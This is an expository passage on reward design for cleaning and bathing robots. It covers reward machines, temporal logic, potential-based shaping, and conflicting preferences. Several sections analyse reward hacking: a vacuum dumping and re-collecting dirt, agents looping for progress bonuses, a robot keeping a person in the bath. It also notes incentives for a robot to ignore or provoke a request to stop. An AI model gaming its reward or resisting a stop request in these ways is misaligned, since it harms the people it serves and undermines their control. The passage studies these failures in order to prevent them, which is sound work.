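A reward that can depend on the robot's whole history can express every consistent preference. Bowling and colleagues note that one way to do this is to reward the robot for each change in how much the history is worth. Suppose the owner values an untouched floor at 0, a vacuumed floor at 4, a floor vacuumed and then mopped at 10, and a floor mopped without vacuuming at −2. Mopping then earns 6 after vacuuming and −2 before it. Vacuuming a second time earns nothing, so the robot has no incentive to keep vacuuming. But such a reward may require a complete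 memory of everything that has happened, which neither the robot nor the person providing the reward can count on having.

Their analysis of the reward hypothesis shows when this memory is unnecessary. They start with a person's preferences between histories, including gambles over histories, and impose five conditions on those preferences.

- *Completeness*: the person can rank any two options or call them equal.
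- *Transitivity*: the ranking has no cycles.
- *Independence*: if she prefers a mopped floor to a vacuumed one, she also prefers a coin toss between a mopped floor and a broken vase to a toss between a vacuumed floor and a broken vase.
- *Continuity*: for any best, middle and worst outcome, some odds between the best and the worst are exactly as good as the middle. Someone who would accept no chance at all of an injured child in return for a cleaner floor violates this.
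- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their worth by a number between 0 and 1. It can shrink the difference but not reverse it.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, showed that the first four conditions let one assign each history a number, its utility, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average. Bowling and colleagues added the last condition and proved that all five hold exactly when the utility splits up step by step:

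utility of (step, then the rest) = reward for the step + γ × utility of the rest

The cleaning instruction violates the last condition. "Mop, wait" is worth −2 and "vacuum, vacuum" is worth 4, so mopping is 6 worse. With one round of vacuuming added before each, they are worth 10 and 4, so mopping is 6 better and the multiplier would have to be −1. If the state records whether the robot has vacuumed, mopping a vacuumed floor and mopping a dusty one become different steps, each with its own reward, and the instruction no longer violates the condition.

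A preference for predictable results can cause the same problem. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent randomly receives a reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the preference is strong enough, the agent should choose the opposite of the first reward so that the total is always 1, but it can do this only if it remembers the first reward.

The theorem is secure, and a version exists in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but its assumptions are generous. It lets the discount factor vary from one step to the next, whereas most robots train with a single fixed one. It ranks two policies equally if they lead to the same histories, which rules out the counterexample about unreachable states. It also assumes that people can state their goals consistently. Bowling and colleagues respond to psychological evidence of human irrationality by distinguishing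 people's goals from how they behave in pursuing them. The distinction is fair, but if a family gives a robot three inconsistent instructions in one morning, its goals are inconsistent as well as its behaviour.

### A reward machine for the kitchen floor

In practice the engineer wants the smallest memory that is sufficient. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe a tidy way to write it down. A reward machine has a finite set of memory states, rules for moving between them when certain events happen, and a reward for each move. A separate program, the labelling function, turns sensor readings into events such as "mopping finished". Here is a machine for the cleaning instruction:

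| Memory state | Event | Next memory state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing done | vacuuming finished | vacuumed | 0 |
| nothing done | mopping finished | failed | 0 |
| vacuumed | mopping finished | drying | 0 |
| drying | robot on wet floor | failed | 0 |
| drying | floor dry | done | 1 |

Any other event leaves the memory unchanged and earns nothing. "Vacuum, mop, wait" now earns 1. "Mop, wait, vacuum" fails at its first step and earns 0, and vacuuming three times also earns 0.

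The robot's new state pairs the old state with the memory state, as in "dry, nothing done" or "dry, vacuumed". The reward is Markov again over these pairs, so any ordinary learning algorithm can use it. Q-learning keeps separate estimates for each pair. With γ = 0.9, mopping is worth 0 in "dry, nothing done" and 0.9 in "dry, vacuumed". Vacuuming again in "dry, vacuumed" is worth only 0.81, so the robot mops next.

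The policy also has to receive the memory state. Otherwise the robot has the same problem as Civit Bertran's bathing robot, which never received a record of which markers had been wiped.

Toro Icarte and colleagues also use the machine to speed up learning. After every action, their algorithm works out what would have happened in each of the other memory states and learns from those imagined cases too. A robot that mops before vacuuming gets no reward, but it still learns how to mop, which it will need later. With a table of estimates and enough practice, this method still converges on the best policy. Another of their methods trains a separate skill for each move between memory states and may not find the best policy. Each skill is trained to finish its own part as fast as possible, so a robot sent to deliver coffee may fetch it from the nearest coffee machine even if another one is closer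 to the office.

Whoever writes the machine must also decide some things that the instruction left open. The table treats mopping too early as final. An owner might prefer the robot to let the floor dry, vacuum and start again, in which case that row should lead back to "nothing done".

### How the memory grows

Five memory states are manageable, but a robot that must vacuum ten rooms in any order can need many more, because it has to record which rooms it has finished. Those ten yes-or-no facts can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. In general, k independent facts can need 2^k memory states. Sometimes fewer are enough. If only the number of finished rooms mattered, the robot would need just eleven states.

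In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks*, Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2025) point out that a robot looking for the best order may have to explore every sequence, which for ten rooms means about 3.6 million. They let the engineer write a short state machine with a counter of remaining jobs, which software then expands. The robot can't learn from the counter alone, because one part of the short machine can cover many stages of the work. In the expanded version, each memory state lists the jobs still to do, and the robot learns one skill per job instead of one per combination. It chooses the next job by the expected number of steps to the finish. In their example with two boxes to deliver, starting with one box takes 12 steps and starting with the other takes 10. The method scaled better than the methods it was compared with in four test environments, although the robot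 still has to choose the next job for each possible set of remaining jobs.

A reward machine has a finite number of states, so it can count only up to a fixed limit. It can handle "mop at most twice", but no reward machine can handle "mop exactly as often as you have vacuumed" if there is no limit on the number of times you vacuum.

### The same instruction in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, offers a more compact notation. Computer scientists developed it to state what a program must do over time, and researchers have since used it for robot tasks and for norms. It adds four operators to ordinary logic: G (always), F (eventually), U (until) and X (at the next step). The cleaning instruction becomes:

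(¬mop U vac) ∧ F mop ∧ G(mop → X(¬floor U dry))

Here "vac" means that the robot has just finished vacuuming, "mop" that it has just finished mopping, "floor" that it is on the kitchen floor, and "dry" that the floor is dry. The symbol ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then". The formula means that the robot does not mop until it has vacuumed, that it eventually mops, and that whenever it finishes mopping, it stays off the floor from the next step until the floor is dry.

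An LTL formula can differ in small ways from what the engineer intended. "Until" in LTL requires the second event to happen eventually, so if the kitchen is too damp for the floor ever to dry, the robot violates the formula even if it did nothing wrong. The formula also covers every later mopping, whereas the machine in the table stops after the first. Software can translate many such formulas into reward machines, so an engineer can write the formula and train the robot on the resulting machine.

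### Why "always" is hard to learn

With an LTL goal, the robot should maximise the probability that its whole history satisfies the formula. For some formulas, no finite amount of practice is guaranteed to be enough for the robot to learn to do this. A simpler rule, "always stay off the white carpet", shows why. Suppose the robot can park in a level spot, where its brakes hold with probability 1 each minute, or a sloping spot, where they hold with probability 0.999999. Over unlimited time, a robot in the sloping spot is certain to roll onto the carpet, so the probability of obeying the rule is 1 in the level spot and 0 in the sloping one.

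The robot has to tell these spots apart by trying them. If the event that reveals the difference has probability q on each try, the robot's chance of seeing it at least once in N tries is 1 − (1 − q)^N. A robot that spends a week in the sloping spot, about 10,000 minutes, has a 1% chance of seeing the brakes slip. Longer practice would help here, but however long the robot practices, it would probably miss an event with a small enough q.

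Littman and colleagues gave an example of this kind. Yang, Littman and Carbin then proved which formulas have this problem in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021). An algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy, with high probability and after a limited number of trials, only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether the formula is satisfied. "Mop within the next 60 minutes" meets this condition, but "eventually mop" and "always stay off the carpet" do not. The cleaning formula contains both "eventually" and "always", so it has no such guarantee either.

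This theorem is about the worst case, and an owner can accept this limitation. If the brakes slipped once in a trillion minutes, nobody would care which spot the robot chose, though the spots would still score 1 and 0 under LTL. Yang and colleagues write that an engineer can get around the difficulty by setting a deadline, making assumptions about the environment, accepting an estimate that may be uninformative, or changing the meaning of the operators.

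Littman and colleagues' *geometric* LTL changes the operators so that each has a fixed chance of expiring at every step. "Always stay off the carpet" then means staying off it for a random length of time. If the chance of expiry is 1% a minute, the rule lasts 100 minutes on average. The probability of satisfying it is then 0.01 / (1 − 0.99p), where p is the probability that the brakes hold for a minute.

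| Brakes hold each minute | Classical "always" | Geometric "always" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 0.999999 | 0 | 0.9999 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A small error in the estimate of p now changes the score only slightly, so the robot can learn from a reasonable number of trials. Each formula still adds memory, which in one example turns a grid of 25 squares into a problem with 98 states.

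Expiring operators bias the robot towards haste. Suppose the kitchen floor takes 60 minutes to dry and "until" has the same 1% chance of expiring each minute. Even a robot that behaves perfectly satisfies "stay off the floor until it is dry" only about 55% of the time, because the operator often expires before the floor dries. A robot trained this way would have a reason to use a barely damp mop, since the floor would dry sooner. The engineer can lower the chance of expiry, but that makes the goal harder to learn.

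### Temporal logic on robots

*Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) describes an early experiment on a real robot. It introduces *truncated* LTL, which gives each finite history a score instead of a yes or no. The score is positive if the history satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it, and its size shows by how much. For "eventually come within 10 cm", a robot at 11 cm and then at 5 cm scores −1 and then 5, and "eventually" takes the larger score, 5. "Always" takes the smallest score over time, and "and" takes the smallest score among its parts.

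A two-armed robot called Baxter had to put a slice of bread in a toaster. A formula for the task required the robot never to hit the table or the toaster, to reach the slot, to keep its gripper closed until then, and to keep it open afterwards. After 80 rounds of training with ten attempts each, the robot succeeded in 10 out of 10 trials. A robot trained with a hand-written reward never learned when to open the gripper.

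The hand-written reward also had memory, so memory doesn't explain this result. It switched from rewarding a closed gripper to rewarding an open one once the hand had come within 3 cm of the slot. But it combined its terms poorly. It added up three weighted terms, so progress towards the slot could make up for bad timing of the gripper. The logic score takes the minimum, so the robot gains only by improving whatever is going worst. However, a part measured on a larger scale can dominate the rest, and Li and colleagues had to rescale the gripper term by hand. They also tuned the hand-written reward's weights by hand, since an exhaustive search on a real robot would have taken too long. Better weights might have narrowed the gap.

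Parac and Ardon (2026) test memory more directly in *RM-VLM*. They train simulated robots with reward machines whose events come from a vision-language model, an AI model that answers questions about images. They compare these robots with others trained without a reward machine, some of which learn from a vision-language model's judgement of the whole task. The table gives success rates, with the best method without a reward machine in the first column.

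| Task | No machine | Machine, events from images | Machine, perfect events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit red, green and blue triangles in order | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pick up red, green and blue boxes in order | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Open a drawer and a window | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Put a cube in a drawer | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Close a drawer and a window, then lock both | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

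Memory can't explain all of these gains. The machine made one of its largest differences on the task with a cube in a drawer, even though the cube is visible in the final scene. This is probably because separate questions about small steps are easier to answer than one question about the whole task. In a further test, which isolates memory, Parac and Ardon asked the model to judge progress on "reach a triangle, then reach a circle" from shuffled images, and compared its judgements with the true order. The correlation was 0.54. It rose to 0.88 when they coloured the objects already visited yellow, so that each image showed the history, and to 0.99 when they split the task at the moment the robot reached the triangle.

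The last row of the table shows how much the results depend on the labelling function. The model was least reliable at recognising a closed drawer or window, and a wrong reading can move the machine to the wrong memory state. Parac and Ardon reduce the effect of these errors by keeping a probability for each memory state. When they treated every reading as correct instead, success on that task fell to 0.16. A cleaning robot would have a similar problem with "floor dry", since dry and damp tiles can look the same to a camera.

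Results on physical robots are more modest. In *RoboStep* (2026), a vision-language model tracks which step the robot has reached. Giving that step number to the policy raised average success over four real tasks from 16.7% to 25.0%. On a task that required precise insertion, the policy without the step number failed every real trial. The comparison is useful because it varies the policy's input. But even with the step number, the policy failed three-quarters of the time on average, so it had other problems. *RoboStep* attributes the drop in success from simulation to real robots to errors in perception, calibration and physics.

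*RoboLongR* (2026) tests a learned reward meant to respect the order of steps, using a real robot arm. The arm had to fetch a tool before wiping a board, for example, or stack three cups before moving them to a basket. On all four tasks, the arm succeeded more often with this reward than with an earlier learned reward. Both methods started from the same ten demonstrations per task, but their reward models differed in more than their treatment of order, so the gain can't be attributed to that alone.

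## Tasks left half done

A robot that stops halfway through vacuuming still leaves the floor cleaner than it was, but one that stops halfway through bathing someone leaves them wet, undressed and cold, worse off than if it had never started. Stopping partway through moving someone from a bed to a wheelchair is even worse, because it can leave the person hanging over a hard floor with only the robot for support. A reward based on the remaining distance to the chair gives half the credit for reaching that position.

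### A bath in five stages

Suppose a bath consists of undressing, washing, rinsing, drying and dressing. For the person, a finished bath is worth 5, an abandoned one −5, and one that never begins 0. The robot completes each stage with probability 0.8, and the first failure ends the bath. Its chance of finishing is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so starting is worth

0.33 × 5 − 0.67 × 5 ≈ −1.7

This robot should leave bathing to a carer.

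Now suppose the engineer writes a reward of 1 for each completed stage. The totals are right for a finished bath (5) and for one that never begins (0). But on average the robot completes 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41 + 0.33 ≈ 2.7 stages, so the expected reward for starting is about 2.7. If the robot jams just before dressing the person, it has earned 4. Even with a bonus of only 0.01 per stage, starting would score higher than not starting, because a sum of positive bonuses is always higher in the middle of a task than at its beginning.

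The engineer could instead give a reward of 5 for a finished bath and 0 for anything else. An abandoned bath then scores the same as one that never begins, so the robot can't lower its score by trying. The expected reward for starting is 0.33 × 5, or about 1.6. Even a robot that completes each stage only one time in ten, and so finishes one bath in 100,000, would have a higher expected reward if it started. Rewarding only success is harmless when a failed attempt leaves a block on a table, which may be why so many robotics projects can do it without trouble.

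Assistive Gym's bathing reward has a similar gap. Erickson and colleagues describe no term for the person's condition when time runs out, and a trial can count as a success with 70% of the markers still on the arm. This does no harm in simulation, where the person can't get cold, but it matters once someone uses such a reward to bathe a real person.

### A penalty for stopping midway

The engineer can fix this by recording the current stage in the state, adding 5 for finishing a bath, and subtracting 5 whenever a bath ends partway through. An ordinary Markov reward can express all of this, so the problem in the five-stage bath is a badly written reward. The table compares the two rewards.

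| Stages completed | Worth if the bath ends here | Worth of carrying on | Stage bonuses earned so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, not begun | 0 | −1.7 | 0 |
| 1 | −5 | −0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | −5 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 3 | −5 | 1.4 | 3 |
| 4 | −5 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | – | 5 |

With the stopping penalty, the robot won't start the bath itself, but it will continue one that someone else has started. It would start the bath only if each stage succeeded more than about 87% of the time.

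That threshold depends on the size of the penalty. If an abandoned bath is worth −1, the robot should start once each stage succeeds 70% of the time. At −20, each stage has to succeed about 96% of the time. A single penalty for all the middle stages is also crude, since a person who is undressed but dry is better off than one covered in soap. Somebody has to assign a value to each of these conditions, ideally after asking the people the robot will bathe.

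The penalty also works only if the robot's success rate in training is close to its success rate in the home. A robot that succeeds at 90% of stages in a simulator calculates that starting is worth 0.9. If the real figure is 80%, it will start baths that it shouldn't. The gap can be much larger, as it was for the robots that tried to wash volunteers in virtual reality.

The program also has to detect that the bath has ended. The robot may run out of battery, lose its grip on a towel or reach a time limit, and the penalty has to apply in all these cases because robots rarely choose an action labelled "abandon". The program has to track the stage of the bath as well, which a reward machine could do if the sensors could distinguish rinsed skin from soapy skin.

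The hardest case is when a person asks the robot to stop. After three stages, stopping incurs a penalty of 5 while carrying on is worth 1.4, so the robot has a reason to ignore the request. The engineer can waive the penalty when the person asks. But after one stage, carrying on is worth −0.9 and stopping without the penalty is worth 0, so the robot would gain if the person asked it to stop, and it could prompt that request by being rough. Even if no robot ever learned to do this, a reward for finishing baths should not give the robot a reason to be unpleasant.

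### When the reward comes at the end

So far the example has ignored discounting. A 20-second trial at ten steps a second has 200 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 200 steps away is multiplied by 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13, so a final reward of 5 is worth about 0.67 at the start of the trial.

Discounting also distorts the stage bonuses. If each stage takes 40 steps, the bonus for undressing the person counts for 0.67 and the bonus for dressing them again counts for 0.13, so the robot is trained to give undressing about five times as much weight as dressing.

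A real bath might take 20 minutes, which is 12,000 steps at the same rate. The final reward then shrinks by a factor of 0.99¹²⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵³, which rounds to zero in the single-precision arithmetic that neural networks commonly use. A bigger final reward can't make up for this, since it would need more than fifty extra zeros. To keep the final reward at 13% of its size, the engineer would have to raise the discount factor to about 0.99983. The robot would then have to learn how its present movements affect rewards thousands of steps later, which is slow and difficult. The engineer could instead have the robot make fewer decisions. If one program chooses the next stage and others carry it out, the first makes only five decisions per bath. Even with a discount factor of 0.99, the final reward then keeps about 95% of its size.

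Penalties shrink with delay too. The penalty for stopping is 5 now but only 0.67 if the robot puts it off for 200 steps, so a robot that predicts it will fail gains by stalling while the person sits wet. A small penalty for every step the person spends wet and undressed can remove this incentive, but it also rewards rushing.

### The vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt

Progress bonuses also cause trouble when a robot can undo its own work, because it can then earn the same bonus repeatedly. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, describes a vacuum cleaner scored on the amount of dirt it collects in an eight-hour shift. The cleaner can maximise its score by collecting the dirt, dumping it on the floor and collecting it again. The chapter recommends rewarding the clean floor instead, for example with one point for each clean square at each step.

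*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a similar result from a 1998 experiment with a simulated bicycle. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded their agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

The engineer could stop the loops by giving each bonus only once, but that would not fix the bath, where each stage bonus already arrives only once. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes more generally that a one-time milestone bonus can't pile up but can still change which course of action scores best. Some shortcuts don't involve loops. In the small simulated room of *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), a flawed reward goes up when the robot picks up dirt or covers it with a rug,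 whereas the intended reward goes up only when the dirt reaches the bin. Covering dirt takes less effort than carrying it, so the flawed reward gives the robot no reason to take it to the bin.

### Paying for changes in progress

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to reward progress without creating these loops. The engineer gives each state a number, its *potential*, written Φ, which estimates how good the state is or how near it is to the goal. The shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

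F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The robot gains when the potential rises and loses when it falls. Over a whole run, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. Every policy gets the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

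The vacuum cleaner example uses γ = 0.9 and one patch of dirt. The potential is −1 when the dirt is on the floor and 0 when the floor is clean. Collecting the dirt earns 1, dumping it loses 0.9, leaving it on the floor for a step earns 0.1, and waiting on a clean floor earns nothing. The table gives the return for three behaviours under three rewards.

| Behaviour | 1 per collection | 1 per step with a clean floor | Potential-based shaping |
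|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the dirt, then wait | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Collect, dump, collect, dump … | 5.3 | 5.3 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Rewarding each collection makes dumping dirt and collecting it again the best policy. The shaping reward is the same for all three behaviours, so when it is added to the clean-floor reward, the right one still scores highest. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that loops can earn some shaping reward. Starting from a dirty floor, one round of collecting and dumping earns 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, the same as doing nothing for those two steps (0.1 + 0.09).

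The guarantee holds even if the potential is a poor estimate of progress. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of shaping is certain to preserve the best policy if the designer knows nothing about how the environment works or what the task reward is.

When a task ends, whether or not the robot completed it, the potential has to drop to zero. Suppose the potential for the bath is the number of completed stages, with no discounting. A robot that completes three stages and then jams earns one point per stage and loses all three when the bath ends, so the shaping adds nothing to its total. If the engineer forgets this rule, the robot keeps the three points. With the rule in place, stage bonuses can guide learning while the stopping penalty determines whether the bath was worth starting.

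The shaping reward can't add the penalty for leaving a task half done. If the task reward is given only for finishing, a bath abandoned partway still scores the same as one never started, because the shaping preserves the task reward's mistakes.

### Safe on paper, uneven in training

The theorem concerns which policy is best, not how easily a robot finds it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested this difference in a small simulated maze, where an agent that sees only its immediate surroundings must find the one gap in a line of wall or lava. Stepping into the lava ends the attempt.

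One group of agents got a bonus for moving closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away. These agents went round in loops and didn't learn the task in any of 20 runs. Without any bonus, agents learned to reach the goal at least some of the time in 19 of 20 runs. As with the bicycle, the loops earned reward. Stepping back and forth forever between two neighbouring squares earns up to about 2 in discounted bonuses, while reaching the goal earns less than 1.

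Potential-based shaping avoided this, but whether it helped depended on the potential. On the lava maze, with the wider of two fields of view, the success rate averaged over training was 56% without shaping, 84% with a potential based on the shortest walkable route, and 45% with one based on straight-line distance. The 45% was not reliably different from the result without shaping. On the easier maze, with the narrower view, 3 of 10 runs with the route-based potential never learned, although every run without shaping did. The researchers tested one explanation for these failures but found it insufficient.

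The potentials were negative because they measured the distance still to go, and the rule about endings required them to become zero when an attempt ended. Stepping into lava ended the attempt, so it brought an immediate gain. With the straight-line potential, the gain was about 0.5 halfway along the route, compared with 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Over a whole attempt this gain cancels out and lava is never the best choice, but an agent early in training hasn't learned that yet. At that stage, 53% of attempts with the straight-line potential ended in lava, against 23% without shaping.

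The same thing could happen in the bath if the engineer uses minus the number of remaining stages as the potential. After undressing the person, the robot earns 1 for washing them and 4 for giving up. The best policy is unchanged, but a robot that learns by trial and error would encounter the larger reward for giving up first. If the potential is the number of completed stages instead, the robot loses 1 for giving up at that point. Both potentials satisfy the theorem, but the second is better for training.

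Engineers now use this kind of shaping on real robots, with learned models estimating progress. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to estimate progress from several camera views and used its estimates as a potential. After adapting the model to a new task with one demonstration, they raised a robot's success rate from near zero to 95% in about 150 attempts, roughly an hour of practice. The model learned progress from the order of events in expert demonstrations, so it counts a scene halfway through a demonstration as half done. It would therefore score a bath at 50% when the person is wet and undressed. Rewarding the robot directly for this score would repeat the mistake of the stage bonuses, but using the score as a potential can't change which policy is best.

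The progress estimate also has to fall when the robot loses progress. *Event2Reward* (2026), which uses learned progress in the same way, warns that otherwise the robot may earn reward for actions that undo its work. If a robot drips soap on an arm it has already rinsed, the estimate should go down.

### Means treated as ends

Engineers sometimes also reward a robot just for being in a promising state, because this seems a mild way to encourage progress. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that such rewards can produce the worst possible behaviour.

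The example has three states, which fit a bath quite well. In the ordinary state, the person is dressed and busy with other things, and the reward is 0. In the middle state, the person is in the bath, which is unpleasant and earns −1 per step. The robot can move on from this state or stay in it. In the final state, the person is clean and dressed, and the reward is a large number M. The person then goes back to ordinary life for a long time before the next bath.

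Suppose M, the reward for finishing a bath, is 20, and 100 steps pass on average between baths. A robot that finishes every bath earns 20 − 1 = 19 in a cycle of about 102 steps, or 0.19 per step. Suppose the engineer then replaces the −1 for each step the person is in the bath with a reward of 1, because baths get people clean. Finishing every bath now earns 21 per cycle, or 0.21 per step, while keeping the person in the bath earns 1 per step. The best policy under this reward is never to let the person out. Under the original reward, that policy earns −1 per step, the worst possible result. Even a reward of 0.2 per step in the bath, a hundredth of the reward for finishing, would be enough to make this policy the best one.

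Marklund and colleagues prove a more general version for these three states. They define a state's *value* as the expected future reward, relative to the average, if the robot starts there and acts as well as possible. The middle state has a low reward but a high value, because it leads to the final state. They then mix the true reward and the value, with weights 1 − β and β. However small β is, the best policy for this mixture is the worst one for the person if M is large enough and the wait between baths is long enough.

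The result shows that rewarding useful intermediate states can fail badly at making a robot work the way a person would. This happens when the robot can't reach the really good states often and can also linger in a state that is valuable only as a step towards them. A bath meets both conditions, but vacuuming a large, constantly dirty floor probably doesn't, since there is always more to clean.

The theorem covers only this small example and its average reward per step, and Marklund and colleagues say their definition of mixing is probably too strict for real settings. But they point to a similar case in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained with a reward learned from human judgements climbed to the top rung and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with compulsive habits, which earns reward when a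 patient resists a compulsion for a minute and so never moves on to longer exercises. A carer would take much longer to notice a rehabilitation robot that kept a patient on the easy exercises than a robot that wouldn't let someone out of the bath.

Using a state's value as the reward is harmful here, but it works very well as the potential in reward shaping. Klassen explains that using the best achievable value of each state as the potential would make learning easy, since every state would then have a value of zero under the shaped reward. A robot rewarded with the value itself collects it at every step that it keeps someone in the bath. With undiscounted shaping, the robot earns only the change in value, so it earns nothing for keeping the person there, because the value stays the same.

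### Being able to go back

A sensible instruction for a robot moving a woman from bed to wheelchair might be "until she is in the chair, always be able to lower her safely back onto the bed". The robot may never need to lower her, but if it follows the instruction, it can stop halfway without doing much harm. A penalty for stopping, by contrast, gives the robot a reason to keep going.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call tasks like this *modal* because they depend on what is possible, not only on what happens. Their main example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". An ordinary reward depends on the state and the action, but whether the robot can return depends on how the environment works. Suppose a cleaning robot is used in two flats, and the pantry door swings freely in one but locks behind the robot in the other. If the state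 records only the robot's position, a reward that penalises entering the pantry is right for the flat where the door locks but wrong for the other.

Skalse and Abate prove that for any single environment with known transition probabilities, some ordinary reward ranks all policies exactly as the modal task does. But if the task really depends on what is possible, no single reward does this in every environment. To write the reward for a particular flat, the engineer would have to work out every state from which the robot can get back. Skalse and Abate argue that this defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is meant to work in environments the engineer doesn't know in advance.

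Skalse and Abate set a demanding standard: the reward must rank every policy correctly. If it only had to make one chosen policy the best, an ordinary reward would always exist, provided that the policy is a fixed rule with one action for each state. They use the stricter standard because robots seldom find the best policy in practice, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones they do find. That seems reasonable for a robot that someone might switch off or call away halfway through a transfer.

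An engineer could add an entry for "can still go back" to the robot's state, and an ordinary reward could then use it. But the robot would need to work out that entry from a model of the room or from experience of similar transfers. An engineer might accept this extra work for a ceiling hoist in one bedroom, where the room doesn't change much and a technician can check where the hoist can safely reverse. The work is harder for a mobile robot that visits many homes, because whether it can put someone back on the bed depends on the person's weight, the height of the mattress and how much charge is left in the battery. Skalse and Abate outline a method for training robots on a wide class of modal tasks, and specialised algorithms already exist for some of them.

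## Preferences that conflict

Even a robot that reliably finishes a bath may have to please two people who want different baths, like the old man who wants a slow wash with pauses and his daughter who is in a hurry to get to work. An engineer who has to turn their wishes into one number will usually score the bath for each of them, multiply each score by a weight and add the results, for example:

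reward = 0.6 × father's score + 0.4 × daughter's score

These weights set a constant exchange rate, at which 2 points for the father are worth 3 for the daughter. If the robot can give the daughter 4 points by taking 2 from the father, her gain adds 1.6 to the reward and his loss subtracts 1.2, so the robot makes the trade. It does this whether he drops from 10 to 8 or from 2 to 0, though most families would treat these cases differently.

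A scalar reward also sets an exchange rate when one person has two goals, such as being clean and being comfortable. Assistive Gym's weights, for example, determine how much force offsets a wiped marker. Learning the weights from people's behaviour doesn't remove the exchange rate. Qin and colleagues trained a robot to estimate a person's weights, but it still adds the resulting preference score to the task reward.

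### Three ways to wash

Suppose the robot knows three routines, and the father and daughter score each from 0 to 10.

| Routine | Father | Daughter | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow wash | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Quick wash | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Compromise, with one short pause | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the father's weight is w and the daughter's is 1 − w, the slow wash scores 10w, the quick wash scores 10(1 − w), and the compromise scores 4 whatever w is. The slow wash scores at least 5 when w is 0.5 or more, and the quick wash scores more than 5 when w is less than 0.5. So no choice of weights makes the compromise score highest, although it is the only routine that gives both people something.

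An engineer tuning w would see the robot switch abruptly from quick washes to slow ones as w passed 0.5, and might conclude that it had never learned the compromise. On a graph of the father's score against the daughter's, the compromise lies just below the straight line joining the slow wash to the quick wash. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* that weighted sums miss solutions below such a line, even when no other solution is better for one person without being worse for the other. If the compromise scored 6 for each person, it would lie above the line, and any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

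A good objection to this example is that the robot could toss a coin each morning between the slow wash and the quick one. Father and daughter would then average 5 each, which is better for both than the compromise's 4, so perhaps the compromise should lose under the weighted sum. This seems correct for some conflicts. If they disagreed about which radio station to play during the bath, taking turns would be fine.

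But a coin toss still leaves one of them with 0 in every bath. Either the father has no pauses, which may frighten or exhaust him, or the daughter is late for work. Over many baths, neither averages less than 5, but the lower score in each bath is 0, compared with 4 for the compromise. Which figure matters depends on whether a good bath tomorrow makes up for a bad one today.

The weighted sum doesn't favour the coin toss either. With equal weights, the slow wash, the quick wash and the coin toss all earn 5, so the robot could give slow washes every day without earning less. No reward can make the coin toss better than both routines, because its expected reward is the average of theirs, which can't be higher than the larger of the two.

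### Which rules fit into one reward

Skalse and Abate start with several Markov rewards, such as one for the father and one for the daughter, and consider any rule that ranks all policies by their expected returns under those rewards. They prove that if a single Markov reward produces the same ranking, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. No single Markov reward over the same states can therefore reproduce the ranking of a rule that isn't equivalent to a weighted sum.

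As in Abel and colleagues' method for finding rewards, a policy's return is linear in how often it takes each action in each state. Two policies with the same return for the father and the same return for the daughter must tie under the rule, and therefore under the single reward. Since all three returns are linear and the single reward's return can't change while the other two stay fixed, it must be a weighted sum of those two, apart from a constant.

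Several rules that people might want for a household robot fail this test.

A *priority ordering* puts one goal strictly ahead of another, for example "safety first, and comfort only to break ties". An engineer might try to express this with a weight of 1,000 on safety and 1 on comfort, but a comfort gain of 2 would then outweigh a safety loss of 0.001. Because a robot can mix policies in any proportion, the safety difference between two policies can be arbitrarily small, so no weight is large enough for every pair. In practice a very large weight may be close enough. Strict priority also has its own drawback, since the safest option for a bathing robot is probably not to bathe anyone.

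A *worst-case goal* ranks policies by their lowest return. Suppose that each minute the robot can earn one point for either the father or the daughter. To maximize the lower total, it should help whoever is behind, which depends on the previous minutes. A Markov reward, however, always has a best policy that ignores the past.

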